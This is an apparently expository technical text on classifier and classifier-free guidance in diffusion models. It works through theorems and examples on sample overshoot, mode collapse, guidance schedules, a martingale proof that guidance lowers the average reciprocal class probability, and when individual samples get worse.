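In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) used such a case to see what guidance does instead. The data fill two unit squares in the plane, one for each class, centred at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$. They guided the deterministic sampler towards the right-hand square. At extra weight $w = 3$ (a scale of 4), the samples crowded towards the side farthest from the left-hand square, although every point in the right-hand square has the same class probability.

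The noised class probability explains the crowding. Once noise makes the two squares overlap, a point farther to the right is more likely to have come from the right-hand square, so the classifier's gradient points right. The guided score is about $2w + 1$ times the target class's own score when a sample is near the other class, and about $w + 1$ times midway between the classes. Near the target class, guidance adds almost nothing, but by then a strongly guided sample has already overshot the square. It returns late in the run, reaches the far edge first and has too little time left to move further in.

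Chidambaram and colleagues prove a one-dimensional version. The two classes are equally common and lie on an interval $[\alpha_1, \alpha_2]$ and its mirror image $[-\alpha_2, -\alpha_1]$. Their densities differ by at most a fixed factor, the scores are exact and the sampler is deterministic. As $w$ grows, the probability that a sample lands close to $\alpha_2$ tends to 1. But the bound is very loose. It places samples above $\alpha_2(1 - 32/\sqrt{\ln w})$, which is negative until $w$ exceeds $e^{1024}$, a 445-digit number. The theorem establishes the direction of the effect, but the evidence that it matters at ordinary values of $w$ comes from experiments such as the one with the squares.

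A second theorem covers classes without edges, namely two normal distributions with variance 1 centred at $+1$ and $-1$. For large $w$ nearly all samples land beyond $\sqrt w$. This case is simple enough to follow at an ordinary scale. Let $u$ be the fraction of the clean picture's amplitude that remains, which rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. The guided path satisfies

$$\frac{dx}{du} = 1 + 2w\,q, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2ux}},$$

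where $q$ is the probability that the current point belongs to the wrong class. Without guidance, every path moves right by exactly 1, which turns the starting noise $\mathcal N(0,1)$ into the class $\mathcal N(1,1)$. With $w = 3$, solving the equation numerically takes the path that starts at 0 to about 2.28. Paths on a line cannot cross, so 2.28 is also the median of the guided samples. The median of the tilted distribution is about 1.49. Guidance has moved the median more than twice as far from the class's centre as the tilted distribution would.

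### When the scores are slightly wrong

A sample that overshoots an interval comes back if the scores are exact, but may not if they are learned. When it overshoots, it passes through regions that noised training data rarely reach, so a network can be very wrong there and still have a tiny average error.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any average squared error $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there are two classes of data supported on intervals, and score estimates within that error, for which sampling with strong guidance almost always ends outside those intervals. The guidance scale at which this happens grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log\log(1/\epsilon)}$. Cutting the error from a thousandth to a trillionth raises that expression by less than a third.

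In their abstract, Chidambaram and colleagues claim that any nonzero error has this effect. Their theorem shows only that some errors at every level have it, so a small average error does not rule it out. The theorem does not establish whether trained networks make such errors. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the largest guidance weight that does not make sampling paths swing away from the data and then return.

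Guidance can also reduce the effect of score errors. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network on a class with one dominant cluster and some rarer ones, against a uniform base distribution. The network's scores were accurate near the dominant cluster and poor elsewhere. Without guidance, the network put many samples where the class has almost none. At guidance scale 3, both the learned and the exact sampler concentrated on the dominant cluster, and their outputs were closer together than without guidance. So the effect of guidance depends on whether it moves samples into or out of regions the network has learned well.

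### Spreading guidance over the noise levels

The guided distribution depends on the whole path, so it also depends on when guidance acts. Jiang and Ma rewrote their formula for a scale $s(t)$ that changes during sampling. In the new formula, the guided density is the class density times the exponential of an integral along the path that weights each moment by $\beta(t)\,(s(t) - 1)$. Here $\beta(t) = g(t)^2$, the rate at which the forward process adds noise, is about 200 times larger at the noisy end of a standard schedule than at the clean end. Jiang and Ma argue that a constant scale therefore acts mostly while the layout and colours are forming, which encourages repeated layouts and garish colours.

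Their proposed schedule is

$$s(t) = 1 + C\,(\bar s - 1)\,\frac{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\beta(t)},$$

where $\bar s$ is the nominal scale and $C$ keeps the total amount of guidance the same as with a constant scale. Dividing by $\beta(t)$ evens out the weight. The factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ reduces guidance when the picture is almost all noise, and $1 - \bar\alpha_t$ reduces it near the end, where small errors in the predicted noise become large errors in the score. The result concentrates guidance at middle noise levels.

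Only the division by $\beta(t)$ comes from the formula, and the other two factors are reasonable guesses. The integral also contains a term that depends on how much the conditional and unconditional scores differ. This term changes with the noise level too, and Jiang and Ma acknowledge that the schedule ignores it.

In their experiments, the schedule helped mainly when guidance was very strong. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, eight DDIM steps and a nominal scale of 23, it lowered FID from 82.3 to 74.5 and colour saturation from 0.47 to 0.33, the level of real photographs. At scale 7, the FID was 67.9, against 67.7 for constant guidance, a difference too small to mean much with 1,000 pictures. With 32 steps at scale 23, the FID advantage shrank to about 3 points, so some of the gain at eight steps probably came from handling coarse steps better.

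### A cruder unconditional model

Most of the analysis so far treats the conditional and unconditional scores as belonging to one consistent joint distribution. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, think this doesn't fully fit real systems, because unconditional models produce much worse pictures than conditional ones, which suggests that they have learned only a blurry version of the data. They therefore model the unconditional distribution as a single normal distribution and the conditional one as a mixture of several. All have the same covariance, and the centres of the mixture's components are equally far from the unconditional centre, measured relative to that covariance.

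With these assumptions they obtain an explicit density for the deterministic sampler in one dimension. Let the unconditional distribution be $\mathcal N(0, \tau^2)$ and the conditional one an equal mixture of $\mathcal N(\mu, \tau^2)$ and $\mathcal N(-\mu, \tau^2)$. At scale $s$ the guided density is

$$\hat p_s(x) = W_s(x)\cdot \tfrac12\Big[\mathcal N(x;\, s\mu,\, s\tau^2) + \mathcal N(x;\, -s\mu,\, s\tau^2)\Big],$$

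$$W_s(x) = \sqrt{s}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{s-1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(F_s(x))\big]^2\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and $F_s$ is that of the mixture in brackets.

The centres of the bracketed mixture are $s$ times as far out as before, which magnifies whatever distinguishes the condition. The sampler would produce this mixture if its starting noise had variance $s\tau^2$. The noise actually has variance $\tau^2$, so extreme starting points are rarer, and $W_s$ corrects for this. $W_s$ is largest at the point the sampler reaches from a starting noise of zero, and it falls off on both sides.

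When $\mu = 3$, $\tau = 1$ and $s = 3$, the middle 80% of samples in the right-hand cluster lie between 1.7 and 4.3 without guidance and between about 6.3 and 9.7 with it. The guided median is near 8.1, whereas magnification alone would put it at 9. Guidance moves the cluster far out but skews it back towards the centre. The zero-noise output in this example is $x = 0$, and almost no samples land there, so "concentration" around that output means a pull towards it, which need not gather samples there.

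The pull is also limited. In any number of dimensions, $W_s$ falls off no faster than a normal density with the original covariance, no matter how large $s$ gets.

Pfrommer and colleagues looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, in the text-to-image model FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, and in ImageNet models they trained themselves. They drew 10,000 samples for each prompt or class at each scale and grouped them into clusters. As the scale rose, samples moved along the line from the unconditional mean to their cluster's mean at scale 12, but showed no net movement along random directions. This is weak support for the model, because the line was chosen using the shifted means, so any systematic shift would show up along it. The inward skew, a more specific prediction, also appeared at high scales.

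One test of the pull towards the zero-noise output used prompts whose pictures split fairly evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. Starting from exactly zero noise often gave damaged pictures, so the test removed only the coarse structure of the noise. A vision-language model labelled 512 samples per prompt at each scale. As the scale rose from 1 to 12, a growing share of samples matched the version in the zero-noise picture, but some still showed the other version. The main plot shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so it does not show how large the effect is for a typical prompt.

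### Why the models disagree

Chidambaram and colleagues find that guidance pushes samples to the far side of the class. Pfrommer and colleagues find clusters that move outwards but lean back towards the centre. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example with normal distributions, guided samples bunch up around zero but do not move on average.

The last difference comes from where the other classes lie. The label $c = 0$ has other labels equally on both sides, so the pushes cancel. In Bradley and Nakkiran's three-class experiment, guided DDIM samples were symmetric for the middle class and lopsided for the outer classes.

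The other two models differ mainly because they assume different unconditional distributions. Chidambaram and colleagues use one that includes the wanted class, so once a sample is well inside the class, the two scores are nearly equal and guidance stops. Pfrommer and colleagues use a single hump that does not reach the clusters, so the two scores still differ inside a cluster and guidance keeps magnifying the difference.

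An exact classifier could not behave in this second way. By Bayes' rule, the class probability is the class's frequency times the ratio of the conditional to the unconditional density. With $\mu = 3$ and $\tau = 1$, that ratio is 45 at $x = 3$ and about 365,000 at $x = 6$, and it keeps growing, so for any class frequency the computed probability would exceed 1 at some $x$. The model of Pfrommer and colleagues therefore describes classifier-free guidance with a poor unconditional network, and they note that it may stop applying if unconditional models improve. The analysis of Chidambaram and colleagues applies better to guidance with an accurate classifier.

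It is also unclear how well either account applies to images, which have many thousands of dimensions. Pfrommer and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Pavasovic and colleagues of two clusters with exact scores. In that analysis, guidance overshoots the class mean and shrinks the variance at any finite dimension, but both errors vanish as the dimension grows. If images behaved like those two clusters, exact guidance would change them very little, and the strong effects users see would have to come mostly from learned networks and coarse sampling steps.

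## Why the class probability improves on average

The exact formulas for the guided distribution either assume special data or require a computation that nobody can carry out for photographs. In *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution*, Li and Jiao (2025) avoided this problem by tracking the average of one divided by the true class probability during sampling. A picture with class probability 0.5 counts as 2 in this average and one with class probability 0.01 counts as 100, while the lowest possible value is 1. They proved that guidance lowers the average for almost any data, and in December 2025 Jiao and colleagues extended the proof to guidance by rewards other than a class probability.

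The theorem assumes a base model that already takes the label as input, exact scores and the random sampler in continuous time. It holds for any extra weight $w$ above 0. Over many runs from the same starting noise, each with fresh noise along the way, the average reciprocal of the final class probability is lower with guidance than without it.

To write down the size of the gain, let $\lambda$ stand for $\bar\alpha_t$, which rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean picture) during sampling. Let $x^w_\lambda$ be the picture at that point of a run with extra weight $w$, and let $g_\lambda(x) = \nabla \log p_\lambda(y \mid x)$ be the exact classifier gradient. Then

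$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{p_{\lambda_1}(y \mid x^0_{\lambda_1})}\right] - \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{p_{\lambda_1}(y \mid x^w_{\lambda_1})}\right] = \int_0^{\lambda_1} \frac{w}{\lambda}\; \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\|g_\lambda(x^w_\lambda)\|^2}{p_\lambda(y \mid x^w_\lambda)}\right] d\lambda.$$

The end point $\lambda_1$ lies just below 1. Every term on the right is nonnegative. The integral is zero only if the classifier's gradient is zero all along the paths, which happens when the picture contains no information about the class. Most of the gain comes from moments when the class probability is still low and the gradient is large.

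(One sentence in the introduction of the December 2025 paper has guidance "increases" the average reciprocal. This is a slip, since the paper's abstract and its corollary both have a decrease.)

### The proof

The key step in the proof is to show that the reciprocal of the class probability is a martingale under unguided conditional sampling. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

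Let $x$ be the current noisy picture and $x'$ the cleaner picture at some later point of the run. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x' \mid x, y) = \frac{p(x' \mid y)\,p(x \mid x')}{p(x \mid y)}, \qquad \frac{1}{p(y \mid x')} = \frac{p(x')}{p(y)\,p(x' \mid y)}.$$

The first formula relies on the noise being independent of the label. To get the expected later reciprocal, multiply the two and integrate over $x'$. The factor $p(x' \mid y)$ cancels:

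$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{p(y \mid x')}\,\Big|\, x, y\right] = \frac{\int p(x')\,p(x \mid x')\,dx'}{p(y)\,p(x \mid y)} = \frac{p(x)}{p(y)\,p(x \mid y)} = \frac{1}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

So the expected value of the reciprocal later in the run equals its current value. The run starts from pure noise, which contains no information about the class, so the reciprocal starts at $1/p(y)$. Without guidance, its average at the end is therefore also $1/p(y)$, whatever the starting noise. That average is 2 for two equally common classes and 1,000 for a thousand equally common classes, whether or not the classes look alike.

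Now add guidance. The gradient of the reciprocal is

$$\nabla \frac{1}{p_\lambda(y \mid x)} = -\frac{g_\lambda(x)}{p_\lambda(y \mid x)},$$

which points exactly opposite to $g_\lambda$. Guidance moves the picture along $g_\lambda$, so it moves it in the direction in which the reciprocal falls fastest.

This alone doesn't prove the theorem, because the picture also moves at random. Random steps can change the average value of a curved function even if the steps average to zero. For example, any step away from $x = 0$ increases $x^2$. Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, accounts for this effect. It splits the expected change of a function over a short time into contributions from the function's own change with $\lambda$, the drift (the non-random motion), and the noise acting on the function's curvature.

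For the reciprocal under unguided sampling, these parts must add up to zero, since the reciprocal is a martingale. Guidance changes neither the function nor the noise. It only adds $w\,g_\lambda\,d\lambda/\lambda$ to the drift, so the expected change of the reciprocal is whatever this extra drift contributes:

$$\frac{w}{\lambda}\; g_\lambda \cdot \nabla \frac{1}{p_\lambda(y \mid x)}\,d\lambda = -\frac{w}{\lambda}\,\frac{\|g_\lambda\|^2}{p_\lambda(y \mid x)}\,d\lambda.$$

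Adding up these changes over the run gives the integral formula. In the rest of the proof, Li and Jiao check that the derivatives don't grow too fast for Itô's formula to apply.

The argument doesn't cover deterministic DDIM sampling. A given starting noise always produces the same image, so there is no randomness to average over and no curvature term for the other terms to cancel.

The argument also assumes that the sampler follows the exact gradient $g_\lambda$. If it follows another vector $\hat g$, the same calculation gives a change in the average reciprocal proportional to the average of $-\,\hat g \cdot g_\lambda / p_\lambda(y \mid x)$. The average reciprocal then falls only if $\hat g \cdot g_\lambda$ is positive on average, with the most weight on pictures whose class probability is low. Jiao and colleagues prove a version of this for a constant push during a very short interval.

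*Commitment Before Realization* (2026) makes a similar argument for masked diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in hidden words. In that argument, the martingale is the probability that the finished text will succeed at its task if the model continues without guidance. To first order, one guided step raises this probability if it shifts weight towards next states from which success is more likely. The first-order effect is zero if the direction of guidance is unrelated to success, and negative if it favours states from which success is less likely. Classifier guidance with exact probabilities avoids this problem because its direction is correct by construction.

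### Why the reciprocal

Few people would choose the average reciprocal as a measure of quality if they could choose freely. Li and Jiao write that they chose it mainly for technical reasons, though they also like that it puts the most weight on bad samples. Applying Itô's formula to the more natural average log class probability shows what the technical reasons are. The average changes at the rate

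$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E\big[\log p_\lambda(y \mid x^w_\lambda)\big] = \frac{1 + 2w}{2\lambda}\;\mathbb E\big[\|g_\lambda(x^w_\lambda)\|^2\big].$$

The class probability rises on average even at $w = 0$, because a picture's class becomes clearer as the noise disappears. Guidance increases the factor multiplying the gradient term, but it also moves samples into regions where the class is already clear and the gradient is small. The formula doesn't settle which effect is larger, so showing that guidance helps would require comparing the gradients along guided and unguided paths. The reciprocal of the class probability avoids this comparison because its expected rate of change without guidance is zero at every point.

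The choice matters because one average can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose two samples have class probabilities 0.01 and 1, and guidance changes them to 0.02 and 0.4. The average reciprocal improves from 50.5 to 26.25, but the average log class probability worsens from −2.30 to −2.41.

Li and Jiao connect their metric to Inception Score, which they relate to the average log class probability. They argue that both improve when a larger share of samples has high class probability, and they leave a theorem about Inception Score itself to future work. Jiao and colleagues describe the two as only "somewhat aligned", which is fair because Inception Score does not measure whether a picture belongs to the requested class. If a sampler asked for spaniels produces a perfect picture of a teapot, that picture can raise the Inception Score but adds a very large term to the average reciprocal.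 Inception Score also tends to rise when the samples cover more classes, which the average reciprocal does not measure.

The theorem does have one advantage over Inception Score, because it concerns the true class probability and the flaws of any particular classifier cannot affect it.

### What follows for a set of samples

A low average reciprocal limits how many samples can have a very low class probability. Let $A$ be the average reciprocal. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with average $A$ exceeds $1/\epsilon$ at most a fraction $\epsilon A$ of the time, so

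$$P\big(p(y \mid x) < \epsilon\big) \le \epsilon A.$$

If $A = 2.5$, at most 25% of the samples have a class probability below 0.1. The reciprocal is never below 1, so applying the same inequality to its excess over 1 gives the tighter bound $\epsilon (A-1)/(1-\epsilon)$, or about 17% here. Both bounds are weak when $A$ is large. With $A = 1{,}000$, the unguided value for a thousand equally common classes, they limit only the share of samples with class probabilities below 0.001.

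There is also a lower bound on the mean class probability. The function $1/p$ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb E[1/p] \ge 1/\mathbb E[p]$, or

$$\mathbb E\big[p(y \mid x)\big] \ge \frac{1}{A}.$$

With $A = 2.5$, the mean class probability is at least 0.4.

Guidance improves both bounds, but the quantities they bound can still get worse. For example, if guidance changes the class probabilities of two samples from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.3 and 0.6, the average probability falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

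| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Average reciprocal | 5.56 | 2.5 |
| Mean class probability | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Share below 0.7 | one half | all |

The average reciprocal falls by more than half because the worse sample contributes most of it. The mean class probability also falls, because the better sample lost more than the worse one gained. The numbers are made up, and real samplers may not behave this way. The example shows only that a lower average reciprocal does not imply a higher mean.

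Li and Jiao claim, in the abstract published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, that guidance lowers the "ratio of bad samples (measured by the classifier probability)". Their theorem doesn't prove this if "bad" means a class probability below some fixed threshold. In the example, the share of samples below 0.7 doubles, as the last row of the table shows. The other version of the abstract correctly describes the result as a fall in the average reciprocal of the class probability.

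The theorem also does not show that more guidance is better, because it compares each value of $w$ only with zero, not with other positive values. The integral is multiplied by $w$, but the expectation inside it is taken over the guided paths, where the gradient and the reciprocal may both shrink as $w$ grows. In the two papers' experiments, the average kept improving as $w$ rose to 10, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

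*Elucidating Guidance in Variance Exploding Diffusion Models* (ICLR 2026) gives rates at which the classification confidence approaches 1 as the guidance strength $\eta$ grows. For variance-exploding models, which add noise without shrinking the original picture, the shortfall from 1 scales as $\eta^{-1}(\log\eta)^2$. For variance-preserving models such as DDPM, which shrink the picture as they add noise, the known rate is $\eta^{-e^{-T}}(\log \eta)^{2e^{-T}}$, where $T$ is the length of the diffusion. At $\eta = 100$ and $T = 5$, ignoring constants, the first expression is about 0.21 and the second about 0.99, so the second rate is almost uninformative about DDPM at the strengths people use. Both rates also allow the confidence to fall between one value of $\eta$ and the next.

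Even a real increase in class probability may not improve the picture. In the earlier example, the two classes have normal distributions of variance 1 centred at $+1$ and $-1$. The reciprocal of the right-hand class's probability at a point $x$ is $1 + e^{-2x}$, which falls from 1.14 at the centre of that class to 1.01 at $x = 2.28$, where the median guided sample landed at $w = 3$. Overshooting the class therefore improves this measure. Li and Jiao contrast their positive result with the overshoot and loss of variance that Chidambaram and colleagues found, but the two findings are compatible because samples can become easier to classify as they leave the bulk of their class.

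### An average that no simulation sees

The unguided average of exactly $1/p(y)$ is odd because it equals 2 for two equally common classes, even if they are too far apart for anyone to confuse. A derivation with two normal distributions shows where the excess over 1 comes from.

Let the classes be $\mathcal N(5, 1)$ and $\mathcal N(-5, 1)$, equally common, and let the first be the target. The ratio of the second density to the first at $x$ is $e^{-10x}$, so

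$$\frac{1}{p(y \mid x)} = 1 + e^{-10x}.$$

At $x = 5$, the centre of the target class, this exceeds 1 by about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Nearly every sample from the target class has a value that a computer would round to 1. But the average of the excess over the target class is

$$\int e^{-10x}\,\mathcal N(x;\,5,\,1)\,dx = \int \mathcal N(x;\,-5,\,1)\,dx = 1,$$

because multiplying the first density by the ratio turns it into the second. The average reciprocal is therefore exactly 2, as the martingale argument requires.

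The integral also shows that the excess is distributed like the other class. Half of it comes from samples below $-5$, which are at least ten standard deviations from the centre of the target class and occur about once in $10^{23}$ draws. A sample at $x = -5$ contributes about $5 \times 10^{21}$. About 98% of the excess comes from samples below $-3$, which occur about once in $10^{15}$ draws. In a simulation with a billion samples, the lowest would typically be near $-1$, and the measured average would be about 1.00003.

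Guidance lowers this average, as the theorem guarantees. For these two classes, the integral formula shows that the average initially falls by about 97 per unit of $w$. An extra weight of 0.001 therefore removes roughly a tenth of the excess, but it moves the average sample by less than a thousandth of a standard deviation, and the whole improvement comes from samples that will never appear.

The two squares that Chidambaram and colleagues used as classes don't overlap, so every clean point of the target square has a class probability of 1. The average reciprocal for clean samples is therefore 1 and cannot improve. If the samples contain even a trace of Gaussian noise, the unguided average is exactly 2, because the noise gives both classes some density everywhere. The theorem applies to samples that still have a little noise, so it describes the second case.

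To compare models, statisticians often need the overall probability that a model assigns to the observed data. One way to estimate it is from the average reciprocal of the likelihood over samples from the posterior distribution. The unguided average reciprocal is the same quantity, with the picture in place of the model's parameters and the label in place of the data. *Computing the Bayes Factor from a Markov chain Monte Carlo Simulation* (Weinberg, 2009) describes the resulting estimate as "unstably sensitive" to samples with unusually small likelihoods. Astro-Informatics' *Harmonic mean estimator*, an online guide to the method, credits Neal with recognising in 1994 that it "can fail catastrophically".

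The same weakness affects experiments on guidance. A sample average of the reciprocal measures only the part of the excess that comes from events common enough to turn up in the sample, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this part falls. If it does fall, the experiment shows that guidance removed some of the visibly misclassified pictures, which is useful to know but doesn't test the theorem. A few pictures can also decide the result. Among 20,000 pictures, a single one to which the judge assigns a class probability of one in a million adds 50 to the average.

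Photographs of similar dog breeds overlap far more than classes ten standard deviations apart, so more of the excess may come from pictures people actually see. How much more is unknown, because it depends on the true class probability.

### Discrete steps and estimated scores

Real samplers take a limited number of steps and use learned scores. For this case, Li and Jiao bound the KL divergence of the continuous guided sampler's output from that of a real sampler with $N$ steps:

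$$\mathrm{KL} \le C\,(1+w^2)\left(\varepsilon^2 \log N + \frac{d\,L^2\,(\log N)^3}{N}\right) + C\,(1+w^4)\left(\frac{L\,M\,(\log N)^2}{N}\right)^2.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, $L$ bounds how quickly the scores change from one picture to a nearby one, $M^2$ bounds the average squared size of the samples and scores, $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error of the learned scores, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. More steps shrink the two terms with $N$ in the denominator, but the term with $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks only if the learned scores become more accurate. Stronger guidance enlarges all three terms.

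The bound shows that a real sampler approaches the continuous one in the limit, but it is far too loose to apply to an actual system. A 256 by 256 pixel colour picture has $d = 196{,}608$ values. With the $N = 4{,}000$ steps used in the papers' experiments, $d \log^3 N / N$ is about 28,000, but the bound restricts the output only when it is below 2. Li and Jiao acknowledge that the bound may not be tight. They also measure the score error $\varepsilon^2$ along the guided paths, where it can be much larger than on noised training pictures.

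Even when a real sampler's distribution is close to the ideal one, its average reciprocal class probability can be much higher, because the reciprocal has no upper limit. Suppose the two samplers match except that one picture in a million from the real sampler has a class probability of one in a billion. The distributions are nearly identical, but the real sampler's average reciprocal is higher by about 1,000.

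To deal with this, Li and Jiao add a term for the worst samples of the real sampler. They estimated its size on ImageNet from 20,000 images, using an Inception classifier in place of the true class probability. They assumed a total variation distance of 0.1 or 0.3 between the real and ideal distributions, which means that 10% or 30% of the samples would have to move to make the two distributions match. Under that assumption, the term measures how much of the gain the real sampler could lose.

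| Extra weight $w$ | Possible loss at distance 0.1 | Possible loss at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44.0% | 44.7% |
| 0.4 | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first column gives the excess reciprocal of the worst 10% of guided pictures, and the second gives that of the worst 30%. The columns are almost the same, which shows that a few pictures determine the average. At $w = 0.2$, the worst 10% account for about 98% of the excess in the worst 30%.

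Guidance at $w = 0.2$ removed a little over two thirds of the measured average's excess over 1, and guidance at $w = 1$ removed about 97%. So on ImageNet, modest guidance gets rid of most of the pictures to which this classifier assigns very low class probabilities. The low possible losses at $w = 1$ and above are weaker evidence that real samplers keep the theorem's gain, because nobody measured the distance between the real and ideal distributions, and the estimate would miss failures too rare to appear among 20,000 pictures.

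## Why some individual samples get worse

The theorem on the average reciprocal allows individual samples to get worse, and Li and Jiao expect this to happen to a small subset of them. This is hard to check because the guided and unguided samplers each produce a distribution of pictures, and nothing inherently pairs a picture from one with a picture from the other. Checking whether a guided picture is worse therefore requires choosing an unguided picture to compare it with.

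### Which samples to compare

Suppose two unguided samples have class probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and two guided samples have 0.6 and 0.8. Whether any sample gets worse depends on how we pair these same four pictures. Both samples improve if we match 0.3 with 0.6 and 0.7 with 0.8, but one gets worse if we match 0.3 with 0.8 and 0.7 with 0.6.

In practice, the two samples in each pair share the same starting noise when generated with DDIM. With DDPM, they also share the noise drawn at every step.

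We can also compare guided and unguided samples without pairing them, by measuring the share of each set whose class probability falls below each threshold. If guidance raises this share at even one threshold, some samples get worse however we pair the two sets. Otherwise, sorting both sets by class probability and matching them in order gives a pairing in which no sample gets worse.

### A class with two humps

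Li and Jiao use a one-dimensional example with two equally common classes. Class 0 is $\mathcal N(0,1)$. Class 1, the target, is an equal mixture of $\mathcal N(1,1)$ and $\mathcal N(-1,1)$, so it has one component on each side of class 0. The odds of class 1 at a point $x$ are the ratio of the two densities:

$$\frac{\tfrac12 e^{-(x-1)^2/2} + \tfrac12 e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{-1/2}\,\frac{e^{x}+e^{-x}}{2} = e^{-1/2}\cosh x.$$

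These odds give class probabilities of 0.38, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.86 at $x = 0, 1, 2$ and 3, and the same values at $x = -1, -2$ and $-3$ as at 1, 2 and 3. A sample improves when it moves away from zero in either direction.

Let $u = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ again be the fraction of the clean amplitude that remains. Adding noise moves the two centres of class 1 to $\pm u$ and leaves every variance at 1, so the odds become $e^{-u^2/2}\cosh(ux)$. Differentiating the log of the class probability $p_u(x)$ gives the classifier's gradient:

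$$g = \big(1 - p_u(x)\big)\,u\tanh(ux).$$

This has the same sign as $x$, so guidance pushes a sample away from zero, whichever side it is on at that moment.

With a random sampler, a run can cross zero. Suppose the noise keeps an unguided run to the right of zero for most of sampling, then carries it left to end at $-1.5$, where the class probability is 0.59. With the same noise, guidance would push the run right before the crossing and left after it, but there may not be enough time left to undo the earlier push. If the guided run ends at $-1$, its class probability is only 0.48.

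How often should this happen? A rough calculation is possible for very weak guidance when both runs share all their noise. Treat the push as proportional to $x$, and ignore the class's own pull on the path. With $\lambda = u^2$, the unguided path is then $B_\lambda/\sqrt\lambda$, where $B$ is a standard random walk in continuous time (Brownian motion). The final gap between the guided and unguided runs is proportional to $\int_0^1 B_\lambda\,d\lambda$. The sample improves when this integral has the same sign as the end point $B_1$. The two have a correlation of $\sqrt3/2$, so their signs agree with probability

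$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\sqrt3}{2} = \frac56.$$

So about one sample in six should get worse at very small $w$. Including a linear approximation of the class's pull lowers this estimate to about one in eight.

### Two pairings in which every sample improves

A deterministic sampler can't produce these reversals in this example. With exact scores, its guided path satisfies

$$\frac{dx}{du} = \tanh(ux)\,\big[1 + w\,(1 - p_u(x))\big].$$

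The right-hand side of the equation is zero at $x = 0$, so a path that starts there stays there. Paths cannot cross, so a path that starts at $x > 0$ stays positive. The guided speed is higher than the unguided speed at every $x > 0$, so the guided path stays ahead of the unguided path from the same starting noise and ends farther from zero. By symmetry, guided paths that start at $x < 0$ also end farther from zero than unguided ones.

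For example, a path that starts at 1 ends at about 1.49 without guidance, where the class probability is 0.59. At $w = 3$ it ends at about 2.23, where the class probability is 0.74. Every sample improves except one that starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero. The same argument works for DDIM with any number of steps, because each step preserves the sign of $x$ and the order of the guided and unguided runs.

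The random sampler also does better than the reversals suggest. In a single DDPM step, guidance moves the sample farther from zero before the sampler adds noise. The same amount of noise is then less likely to leave the sample within any given distance of zero. Repeating this argument over all the steps shows that guidance does not raise the share of samples below any class probability. Matching the guided and unguided samples by rank therefore gives pairs in which no sample gets worse.

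So in this example, guidance doesn't increase the chance that a random sample of class 1 will be bad. But if a good sample was generated without guidance, rerunning the same random numbers with guidance may well produce a worse one.

### The experiments on the share improved

Li and Jiao simulated this example with 4,000 DDPM steps and exact scores. They ran 10,000 trials for each extra weight $w$, from 0.01 to 10, and recorded how often the guided class probability was at least as high as the unguided one. They also measured this frequency on ImageNet, running 20 trials for each of the 1,000 categories and again using the Inception classifier's output in place of the true class probability.

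Jiao and colleagues report the same experiments and find that the share of samples that improved stayed below 1 at every weight tested, on both data sets. The average reciprocal still improved, and they take this as confirmation that guidance raises overall quality without improving every sample.

In the two-class example, the reciprocal is $1 + e^{1/2}/\cosh x$, which always lies between 1 and 2.65. No rare sample can therefore dominate the average, and 10,000 trials are enough to measure it to within about 1%. This makes the simulation a much better test of the theorem than the ImageNet experiment, where a few pictures determine the result.

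The share of samples that improved is harder to interpret. Jiao and colleagues state that each guided run started from the same noise as its unguided counterpart, but they do not mention sharing the noise added at each step. If the two runs shared only the starting noise, they are close to independent draws. With the paper's starting value of $\bar\alpha_t = 1/4000$, a change of 1 in the starting noise moves the final unguided sample in the two-class example by at most about 0.04.

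When guided and unguided samples are drawn independently, a share below 1 is not evidence of harm. At $w = 0.01$ the two distributions are almost the same, so the guided sample should be better in about half of the pairs. Stronger guidance raises the share, but chance still keeps it below 1. Even if guidance moved every sample to exactly $\pm 2$, about 16% of independent unguided samples would lie farther out and count as better.

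If the runs shared all their noise, the fraction of samples that improve at small $w$ should instead be near the five in six from the rough calculation. The remaining samples would be real reversals, though only for that pairing of runs.

On ImageNet, the share also counts a fall from 0.9991 to 0.9990 as a worse sample, just like a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Some apparent declines may be errors by the Inception classifier. The experiment is consistent with guidance making some photographs worse, but if the runs did not use the same step noise, the share would have been below 1 anyway. Running DDIM from the same starting noise, or counting the samples below each threshold, would be more informative.

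### When confidence provably never falls

For some data, guidance makes no sample worse, even under the ordinary pairing. In *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that when each class is a single normal distribution, under certain conditions, a guided run never has a lower class probability than the unguided run with the same starting point. This holds throughout the run for DDIM, and for DDPM with shared step noise, including when the samplers take finite steps.

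All classes must occur with positive probability and have the same covariance, equal to the identity matrix. The class centres must also be nearly perpendicular when seen from some reference point $\mu_0$. If $\mu_y$ is the centre of the target class and $\mu_{y'}$ another centre, the condition is

$$\big|\langle \mu_y - \mu_0,\ \mu_{y'} - \mu_0\rangle\big| \le \varepsilon \le \tfrac13\,\|\mu_y - \mu_0\|^2.$$

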